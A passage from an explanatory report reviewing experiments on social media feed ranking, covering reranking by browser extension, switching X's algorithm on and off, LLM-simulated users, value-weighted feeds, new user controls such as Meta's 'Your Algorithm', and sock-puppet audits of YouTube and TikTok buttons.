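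A direct test would be to show the reminders to two groups but keep one group's responses out of the training data. The four-group design in *PIE* does this for exploratory videos. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose responses were in the training data, retraining would be the cause.

Despite this uncertainty, the experiment shows several weaknesses of short tests. A company that counted only how many people watched a reminder would have called the campaign a success. A one-week test of late-night use would have caught the increase, but the company could have dismissed the increase as a novelty effect. It took two months of data to show that it lasted.

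It is also hard to keep the two groups in an A/B test separate when the system learns from its users. The platform trains its model on everyone's behaviour, so the treatment group's responses may have changed what the control group saw. Luo and colleagues think this would make the true effect larger than their estimate. For the same reason, a test on 10 percent of users may not predict the result of a full launch, when the whole training set would reflect the change.

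### What companies choose to measure and publish

Companies usually decide which tests to run and which results to release. LinkedIn and Pinterest both reported more representative results without harming the business. That may well be typical, but a company has little reason to publish a test in which a fairness change drove users away, and outsiders can't count the tests it kept private. Much of what is known about the weaker results at Facebook comes from leaks.

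The outcomes a company measures also reflect its priorities. LinkedIn counted messages instead of hires, and Pinterest counted clicks and purchases. The short-video platform recorded how long people stayed up, but not whether they slept badly or felt worse. Such measures are precise and easy to collect, while surveys of well-being need very large samples to detect an effect. One Facebook document described the company's measures of user sentiment as often "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". If a platform decides what to launch using measures that change within two weeks, it will tend to overlook harms that take longer to appear.

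Platforms keep some of this control when outside researchers run the experiments. TipTop let Kalra publish anything as long as the company remained anonymous, but it would not remove toxic posts directly because it feared accusations of political bias. Kalra therefore had to replace the whole feed, which Kalra calls "a blunt instrument for a precision job", and could only simulate more targeted remedies. In those simulations, mixing personalised and average content reduced the spread of toxic posts while losing fewer users. The Chinese platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how large the bonus was. Since neither platform's name is public, other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiments or check whether the systems still behave the same way.

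## Independent experiments that replaced the ranking

Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's help by changing the feed inside each participant's web browser. This lets them decide what to test and publish, and try rankings that no company has offered. But they have to find and pay their own participants.

### How a browser extension changes a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test that used a browser extension to reorder posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension is a small program that people add to their web browser, and it can read and change the data that a website sends. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension requested the first few dozen posts from the platform and sent their text to the researchers' server. Software there scored and reordered the posts, and for some participants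 it also removed posts or added new ones. The extension then passed the new list to the web page, which displayed it in the site's usual design. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where the platform had put them.

Reranking takes time, and a slower feed could change people's behaviour by itself. The researchers therefore set the server to return every list after half a second. The control group's posts went through the same server but came back in the platform's own order, so both groups had the same delay.

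Large language models can score a post against a written description, so researchers can try a new criterion without first collecting thousands of labelled examples.

The platform still influences a feed re-ranked by an extension, because the extension works on posts that the platform's recommender has already chosen from a much larger pool. In this study, the extension also left everything after the first batch in the original order. The study therefore tested a change to the re-ranking stage, though some rankers also added new posts.

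### Ten days with less hostility on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension on X with 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to the 2024 preprint, X sent posts in batches of 35, including five advertisements. A classifier picked out the political posts, and the extension moved only those.

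A language model then scanned posts for antidemocratic attitudes and extreme hostility toward the other party. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) gives examples such as posts that advocate violence or reject cooperation between the parties. Some participants saw fewer of these posts, some saw more, and the rest kept their usual feeds.

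The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more became colder. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties. Researchers usually measure affective polarization as the gap between people's ratings of each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray, Baker and colleagues put the fall in polarization in Piccardi's experiment at 2.1 points.

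The hostile posts themselves probably caused the effect, because it reversed when exposure to them was reduced instead of increased. If people had only been reacting to an unfamiliar feed, both groups should have moved in the same direction. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade as people got used to the new order.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and its main analysis covers 9,386 people. Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods and had a panel of academics judge the entries. They tested three entries and two simpler rankers of their own choosing, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. Each ranker had between 1,300 and 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700.

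Uprank Bridging sorts posts and comments by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from classifiers that Jigsaw trained on human ratings of online comments. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses the same average, B, but subtracts two others:

score = B − ½P − ½T

P covers manipulative or divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a moving personal story that blames the other party for a death scores 0.6 for B, 0.8 for P and 0.2 for T, while a mild comment on the same subject scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the story first, with 0.6 against 0.4, but after the subtractions the comment comes first, with 0.3 against 0.1. On average, both rankers moved posts by about 30 percent of the list's length,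 or 15 places in a list of 50.

The three rankers from the competition changed which posts people saw:

- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with bridging content. A language model had to predict that both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each new post valuable, interesting and engaging. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's views.
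- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict common beliefs about the parties. One example in its instructions is that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- Add News inserted stories on topics the person already read about, up to 15 percent of the feed. They came from 95 outlets with good reliability ratings, and the software drew a quarter from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

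For at least the first two weeks of the six-month study, every participant saw the platform's order, which gave the researchers a baseline. The two Jigsaw rankers started on September 6, and the other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. The final survey took place from January 10 to 20, so most participants who took it had used a new ranking for three to four months.

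### A small fall in polarization

Across all five rankers, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The index combines the thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. The effect is so small that if you picked one person from each group at random, the person with a new ranking would be less polarized under 51 percent of the time.

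The thermometer gap alone fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term rise in the United States of about 0.6 points a year, so the fall would undo roughly two and a half years of that increase.

In the table below, polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and a negative experience score means people reported worse experiences. The other columns show the change in active minutes per day. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

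| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
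| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had significant effects on polarization by themselves. This does not establish that they work better than the other rankers, because the differences between rankers are small compared with the margins of error. Stray, Baker and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw rankers from each other.

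The overall result is also fairly fragile. The 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and the fall in the index would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. But all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and the 1.5-point fall is compatible with Piccardi's 2.1 points, so a small real effect seems more likely than none.

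When the researchers left out everyone who had used X during the baseline period, the estimated reduction in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Changing the feed on X may have caused most of the effect, but the difference could also be due to chance, since the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate.

### Time, experience and the outcomes that did not move

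The new rankings cut the time participants spent on Facebook through their desktop browsers by about 7 percent and on Reddit by about 11 percent, but raised it by about 11 percent on X. People on X also liked, shared and commented more. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit through these browsers.

The increase in time spent on X is evidence against the common assumption that platforms have already found the ranking that keeps people longest, at least for desktop users. But total time across the three platforms fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, a drop significant only at the 10 percent level, so better rankings may still reduce usage overall. Some people may have moved from Facebook to X, which would benefit X but not Facebook. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so the increase was not a general effect of bridging content.

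Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and this result is statistically stronger than the fall in polarization. The survey asked whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray, Baker and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that news is often unpleasant and that both rankers showed people posts from accounts they did not follow.

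Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but the worst effect on users' reported experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the better compromise, since it reduced polarization by nearly as much without a significant decline in reported experience. A platform that tested both and kept the one its users preferred would probably make the same choice, but in other cases this method might reject a ranker that was good for society and unpleasant to use.

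The researchers found no overall effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much violence the other party supports. People also did no better at telling real headlines from altered ones, even with Add News, which its designers built to improve users' knowledge. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but this was a secondary outcome.

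### Who took part and what the extension could not reach

Participants in the challenge had to use Chrome and do at least 30 percent of their social media browsing on a computer. Their phones still showed the platforms' ordinary feeds, so they received only part of the treatment. This probably made the measured effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking everywhere.

Recruitment cost more than $400,000. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis. Only 3,739 took the final survey, but some of the others took one before the election, so 53 percent of the sample answered at least one follow-up survey.

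Losing this many people does not necessarily bias the comparison between groups. Those who left in the first week could not have been reacting to a new ranking, because the new rankings had not started yet. After that, people with new rankings were about as likely to answer the surveys as the control group. But the results describe an unusual set of users, who agreed to let researchers watch their feeds and kept the extension installed. Of these users, 62 percent identified as Democrats or leaned Democratic.

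The experiment could not capture network effects either. A participant's friends still had their ordinary feeds, and politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarization if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because people who saw less hostile content might share less of it and the ranking would reward creators for constructive posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to write posts that score well on compassion while still attacking the other side.

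### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can also work without a platform's help by using a setting it already offers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study.

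Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run two experiments at once. Among people who had used the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among people who had used the algorithm, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with significant results in bold.

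| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
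| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. For example, the share who gave answers critical of the Trump investigations rose from 19.6 to 25.2 percent. Switching it off did not move opinions back. The group that switched it off was about three times as large as the group that switched it on, so having too few participants does not explain the lack of effect.

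Gauthier and colleagues think the main reason is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. For several hundred participants, they collected up to 100 posts from each of the two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58 percent less likely. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so people still see them after switching the algorithm off.

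To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain after the seven weeks. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This feedback loop runs through the user's own list of followed accounts, so its effect on the data lasts even if the company deletes its ranking model.

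The explanation fits the results, but no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study. Gauthier and colleagues compared two separate groups. People who chose the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others, and such differences may also affect how people respond to political posts. Reweighting the data to balance the groups on measured characteristics did not change the results, but it can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

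The asymmetry may also help explain why Meta's 2020 experiments found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Participants had already used the algorithmic feed for years, so its influence on whom they followed could have continued after the switch.

The results for affective polarization may differ because Gauthier and colleagues changed whether X's algorithm chose the posts, while Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down. A chronological feed can still contain plenty of hostility if the person follows hostile accounts. Reducing polarization may require choosing posts for that purpose.

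### When people like what misleads them

A platform could also avoid engagement signals by asking users which posts they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts from their own algorithmic and chronological timelines. The engagement-based algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility toward the other party than the chronological timeline did. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

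Milli and colleagues then worked out what the feed would contain if it ranked posts by these stated preferences. Angry and hostile posts became less common, but the feed also risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. Nobody used this feed over time, so the study measured what people would see, not how their attitudes would change. The result suggests that people don't want all the hostility they respond to, but that asking them what they want is not a reliable way to broaden what they see.

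A more recent experiment points to another problem with relying on what users say. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, built a miniature social media platform and recruited about 1,500 people in the United States, half liberal and half conservative. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 of them first voted on 72 short posts arguing for positions on six topics. Another 1,000 stated their beliefs, read three posts on each topic, and stated their beliefs again.

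The researchers assigned each reader to one of five methods of choosing posts. The posts were random, popular with anyone, popular with the reader's own political side, popular with both sides, or likely to make the group's judgements more accurate. Burton and colleagues call the last method "intelligence-based ranking".

Posts popular with the reader's own side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any of the alternatives, yet readers found these posts more insightful. A platform that asked readers which feed was best could easily have chosen the most misleading one.

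Posts popular with both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy most clearly on questions with a factual answer. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* reports that the effects varied considerably by topic and that neither approach was always better. The experiment measured beliefs right after people had read a handful of posts, so the changes may not last.

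### What simulated users can add

A field experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it would help to know in advance which rankings are worth testing. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out with simulated users in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They gave copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, different ages, genders and levels of education, and prompted them to act like people on X. In each of 20 rounds, a copy received 40 real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. The analysis covers 13,835 of these simulated users.

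Li, Wertz and colleagues studied how to get people to engage with reliable news. The table shows how many times per round the average simulated user engaged with a news post, and what share of all its actions involved news.

| Feed | News actions per round | Share of all actions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1 |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6 |
| Two added, apparently from celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0 |
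| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0 |
| Two added near the top | 1.618 | 40.8 |

They compared the results for added news with an earlier experiment in which researchers got YouTube to recommend more news to real people. To allow for the different amounts of news, they divided the increase in news engagement by the increase in news shown:

efficiency = rise in news as a share of engagement / rise in news as a share of the feed

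This was 1.33 for two added posts, 1.11 for four, and 1.36 for the people on YouTube. The agreement is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the YouTube study measured viewing instead of likes and comments.

The most impressive result in the table is the least trustworthy. In the unchanged feed, 70 percent of the simulated users' actions involved the first three posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour the beginning for unrelated reasons. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore warn against taking the size of this effect literally, and there is no comparable human experiment to check it against.

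The simulation also measured only engagement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarization, worsened people's experience and did not improve their knowledge. Counting likes would not have revealed any of these results. Simulated users can help researchers discard weak ideas at little expense, and the best test of their value would be to publish the simulation's prediction before running the human experiment.

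### Replacing one designer's values with another's

Every ranker in these experiments depends on somebody's judgement of what people should see. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic lowers a post's score for moral outrage, which Jigsaw defines as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the poster's ethical standards. That definition covers much partisan abuse, but also posts protesting against police violence or corruption. Challenging Stereotypes filters out strongly partisan and excessively pessimistic posts, and someone had to decide how much pessimism is excessive. A critic could reasonably object that these experiments shift control of the feed from company engineers to professors.

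Stray, Baker and colleagues reply that they want to make political conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. They judged their success by measures other researchers had already developed. They also chose most of the rankers through open competition and published the weights, which is more than most platforms do.

This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of imposing values, because even the choice of outcome is open to dispute. Stray, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization leads to support for undemocratic behaviour or violence, and they found no change in support for violence in their own results. Someone who thinks hostility toward a particular party is justified may see no benefit in reducing it.

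A stronger defence is that no ranking is neutral. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in participants' X feeds, posts expressing personal values, such as pleasure and novelty, were much more prominent than posts expressing social ones, such as caring and tolerance. X had not asked its users whether they wanted that emphasis. Keeping the existing ranking therefore also favours certain values, but this doesn't show that any particular replacement is better.

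Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose letting users choose the values themselves. They use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which describes 19 basic human values, including tradition, achievement, caring and personal security. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbours have similar motivations and opposites tend to conflict. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The post's rank then depends on

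score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's score on a value and w is the user's weight. Suppose someone sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5. A post about volunteers that scores 5 on caring and 0 on power gets 5. A post about a politician's charity event that scores 4 on both gets 2, so it appears lower. The formula has the same form as a platform's scoring formula, but it weights values instead of predicted responses, and the user sets the weights.

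This works only if the language model can recognise the values in a post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of human raters on 4,562 posts. The model differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while an individual rater differed from the other raters by 1.07. The model is therefore about as good as one person, but people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

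One experiment tested whether users could recognise a feed ranked by a particular value. Each of the 141 participants saw four pairs of feeds made from posts on their own X timeline. One feed in each pair ranked posts by a value the participant had rated as important in a questionnaire, and the other kept X's order. Participants identified the feed that reflected the value 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

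In the other experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They correctly picked out their own feed 63 percent of the time overall, 73 percent if they had changed one slider and about 62 percent if they had changed more. If those who didn't recognise their feed guessed, only about a quarter recognised it. Users may feel in control without being able to tell whether the controls are doing what they asked.

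The feeds that users designed were almost unrelated to X's order, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as evidence that X's ranking does not reflect what users want. Their formula ignores engagement except to break ties, so even a user who was happy with X would probably end up with a very different order. Better evidence comes from the weights, which tended to match users' answers to the questionnaire about their values.

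User-chosen weights reduce the designers' power but don't remove it. Designers still choose the list of values, the instructions for the language model and the pool of posts. In these tests, X had already selected those posts for engagement. The sliders express only part of what people want. One participant cared about nature but turned that value down because people on Twitter would "amplify the worst part" of any discussion about it.

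Giving people what they choose can also conflict with reducing polarization. Someone could turn down tolerance and turn up values their own side favours, creating what Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call a "value bubble". They suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from its typical level in the population, or adding posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Either measure would give some of the choice back to the designers. Each test lasted a single session, so nobody yet knows which feeds people would settle on or whether those feeds would change how they feel about one another.

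## Tests of the controls given to users

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built their own sliders, but most people have only the controls a platform puts in its app. These include buttons, topic lists and, more recently, boxes where users can describe the feed they want. Such controls could remedy designer values if they let users overrule the designers, and dataset bias if they let users correct wrong inferences from their past behaviour. Whether they do either depends on what the platform does with the user's input.

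### What each control changes

Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, lists about 20 settings for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Some of them, such as daily time limits, don't affect recommendations. Across the industry, there are six kinds of controls that do affect recommendations.

| Control | What it changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback on one item | Adds a signal about that item and similar ones | A "Not interested" button |
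| Topic or keyword filter | Hides or reduces matching items | A list of words the user doesn't want to see |
| Reset | Clears the interests the system has inferred | Instagram's reset of recommendations |
| Plain-language instruction | Adds a stated preference to the ranking | A request for more posts about podcasts |
| Non-personalised feed | Turns off ranking by predicted interest | Newest posts first, from followed accounts |
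| Third-party feed | Lets someone outside the platform do the ranking | Paper Skygest on Bluesky |

A keyword filter is the easiest control to test, because a post containing the word either appears or doesn't. It is also crude. Meta suggests that a vegetarian could hide suggested posts containing the word "meat", but that filter could also hide a recipe for meat-free burgers.

A reset deletes the user's record but keeps the designers' objective, so the same formula starts learning again from whatever the user does next. A chronological feed doesn't use the formula, but it still shows posts from the accounts the user follows, and the old algorithm may have influenced which accounts those are, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

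European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* criticizes most of them for making this option hard to reach or not keeping it switched on. It argues that users should also be able to choose a recommender from another provider. Researchers at Princeton have built a tool for making a feed from scratch. In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz (2026) describes the tool as a way to study what people do with that freedom.

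### The new written controls

In December 2025, Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* announced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, the app's short videos. The feature shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. A change in one place applies to all three. A label such as "From Running" marks posts recommended because of a listed interest.

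Meta launched a version of Your Algorithm for Facebook's Feed and Reels in October 2026, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, Facebook builds the list of interests from what the user does in the app. The user can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot what they want to see more of.

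Threads has a more temporary version. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and makes a request, and the feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. In June 2026 Threads added "Your Algo", which keeps requests private and lets the user choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization*.

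The list of inferred interests may be the most useful part, since a user can't correct a mistake without knowing about it. But recommenders usually represent a person's tastes as a long list of numbers, and a summary in words may leave out much of what drives the ranking. Meta describes these tools mainly in terms of topics. A user can ask for more posts about running, but has no setting for how much a predicted comment should count toward a post's score, so the designers keep control of the scoring formula.

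There is good evidence that written preferences contain useful information. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, along with item descriptions. With no training on the task, the model predicted choices about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. Combining text and interactions worked better than either alone. However, the test used reviews of particular products, which are usually more detailed than a request for "more podcasts". It was also run offline, so it has the same weaknesses as other tests on recorded data.

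### When an instruction conflicts with behaviour

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. The reader can now tell the system to stop, but a difficulty arises if they later watch one more video about the illness.

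Meta treats users' instructions as one signal among many. In 2022, Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing one would temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of that post and similar ones, according to a company statement quoted in Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate*. In an engineering post from the same day, Meta (2022) noted that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, while the new buttons supply far fewer. The 2026 controls follow the same approach. Trattner reports that Facebook's recommendations can change within a session, but the system combines the user's instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson adds that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

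Meta has not published the formula, but a simple version shows what follows from this approach. Let the score of a post be

score = E + b × m

where E is the usual engagement score, m measures how well the post matches the topic from 0 to 1, and b is the strength of the instruction. Suppose a disaster video has an E of 0.30 and the best alternative has 0.18. A "show less" instruction with a b of −0.10 lowers the video to 0.20, so it still comes first. With a b of −0.15 it falls to 0.15 and loses its place. If the user then watches a few such videos and E rises to 0.35, the video returns to first place even though the instruction is still in force.

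A request for more of something can also keep E higher after the request expires, much as the effects of the sleep reminders studied by Luo and colleagues continued after the bonus ended. If the user ignores the extra posts, the request has little lasting effect.

Whether behaviour should override a user's instruction depends on what the behaviour reflects. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a typed instruction probably reflects a considered preference, whereas watching a video may reflect impulse alone. A system that lets enough viewing cancel an instruction therefore risks following the impulse the user was trying to control. This danger is real where watch time strongly influences recommendations. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* describes an investigation in which a platform led automated accounts into narrow rabbit holes based on watch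 time alone.

Instructions can also go out of date, and users forget that they gave them. To deal with this, Trattner's proposal is that a pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" can adapt to later behaviour, as long as the platform explains this. TikTok already tells users that its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely.

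### Audits of YouTube's buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of YouTube's controls, *Does This Button Work?* It used data from 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension that added a button to YouTube videos for rejecting recommendations. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the person's group, or no feedback in the control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones between the groups.

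| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented (%) |
| --- | --- |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43 |
| Remove from watch history | 29 |
| Dislike | 12 |
| "Not interested" | 11 |

"Not interested" prevented 11 of every 100 unwanted videos that a user would otherwise have received. YouTube objected that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints. That is a fair point about what YouTube promises with the buttons, but a user who rejects a video about a war may well want fewer videos about that war.

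Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users so that researchers can record what a platform shows them. Each account first watched many videos on one topic, which filled its homepage with similar ones, and then repeatedly used one method to remove them. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. Neither the viewing nor the removal methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

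The same button was the least effective control in one audit and the most effective in the other. YouTube may have improved it between the two, but the audits also differed in ways that could explain the gap. Mozilla's participants rejected videos now and then while otherwise using YouTube as they liked, and some probably kept watching related videos. The sock puppets had a short history on a single topic and rejected it persistently. The 88 percent is therefore closer to what a determined user with a new account could achieve, and the 11 percent is closer to what an ordinary user gets.

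*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), a sock-puppet audit, compared ways users can signal that they want more of something. Following an account influenced later recommendations most, ahead of liking a video and watching it for longer. A single deliberate action can therefore outweigh a single longer view. But most people watch videos far more often than they like them or follow accounts, so watch time could still have the most influence overall. The audit did not test how well TikTok's controls remove unwanted content.

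No independent tests of "Your Algorithm" on Instagram or Facebook, or of the two Threads features, appear to have been published by early December 2026. In November, Trattner described such tests as the next step, including whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a suitable baseline. The older audits can't substitute for these tests because they covered buttons on other platforms, and Meta warns in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* that the system's models and their input signals change frequently.

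A sock-puppet test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give two sets of accounts the same history, have one set ask for fewer disaster videos, and then have both sets watch one such video a day. If the two sets' feeds became alike again before the instruction expired, watching the videos would have overridden it.

### Changing the feed or the record from outside

Users can also install software that changes their recommendations without relying on the platform to honour a request. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (2026), Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested two such methods for reducing exposure to content such as violence, sexual material and hate speech on YouTube. Downranking moves harmful recommendations further down the list, and replacement swaps them for other videos. Both can also affect future recommendations, because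 they change what the user is likely to click on next.

The experiment had 18 conditions, each with 1,000 sock puppet accounts. The conditions combined three treatments (downranking, replacement or none), two locations (the homepage and the "Up Next" list) and three levels of initial exposure to harmful content (0, 25 or 50 percent). Each account went through 30 rounds of recommendations and responses, enough for the feedback loop to have an effect.

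Downranking was more reliable than replacement. In one comparison, the harmful share of recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without treatment and fell by 0.9 points with downranking, a difference of about 15 harmful videos per 1,000 recommendations. Replacement had weaker and less consistent effects on the final feed. Most of the benefit was on the homepage, as in the audit by Liu and colleagues, and most of the overall reduction was in content showing or encouraging physical harm.

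These reductions are modest, and they may differ for real users because a sock puppet chooses videos by a fixed rule. Downranking would achieve less for someone who scrolls down to find violent videos or searches for them, while someone who wants to avoid them might gain more by also pressing "Not interested".

Another method changes the user's watch history. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues wrote a browser extension that played news videos in a background tab, so that YouTube recorded them as watched. The videos came from 39 outlets that an independent rating company had judged reliable and politically balanced.

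Yu and colleagues first used 8,600 sock puppets to find out how many news videos to play and which ones. The puppets replayed the real watch histories of 215 people, with 40 puppets for each history. Half of the puppets also played a news channel's most popular videos, and the other half played its most recent. Some played a fixed number of news videos, from 0 to 10, and others played a number proportional to the length of the history. At a rate of 10 percent, for example, a puppet played five news videos if the person had watched 50 videos.

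They then ran a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users. In the first week, the extension only recorded their activity. For the next two weeks, it played news in the background for one group and showed another group a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The control group saw no change.

Playing the videos increased how much news YouTube recommended and how much people watched, and the increase continued after the extension stopped. Recommendations and viewing also became more politically diverse, especially among conservatives. The banner had no observable effect on viewing. These results suggest that many people watch little news partly because YouTube seldom recommends it, since people who simply disliked news would have ignored the extra recommendations. But one banner is a weak test of persuasion, so other appeals to users might still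 work.

The experiment also measured both directions of the feedback loop and found that recommendations affected what people watched more than their viewing affected later recommendations. A user who tries to correct a feed only by watching different things is therefore working against the stronger of these two effects.

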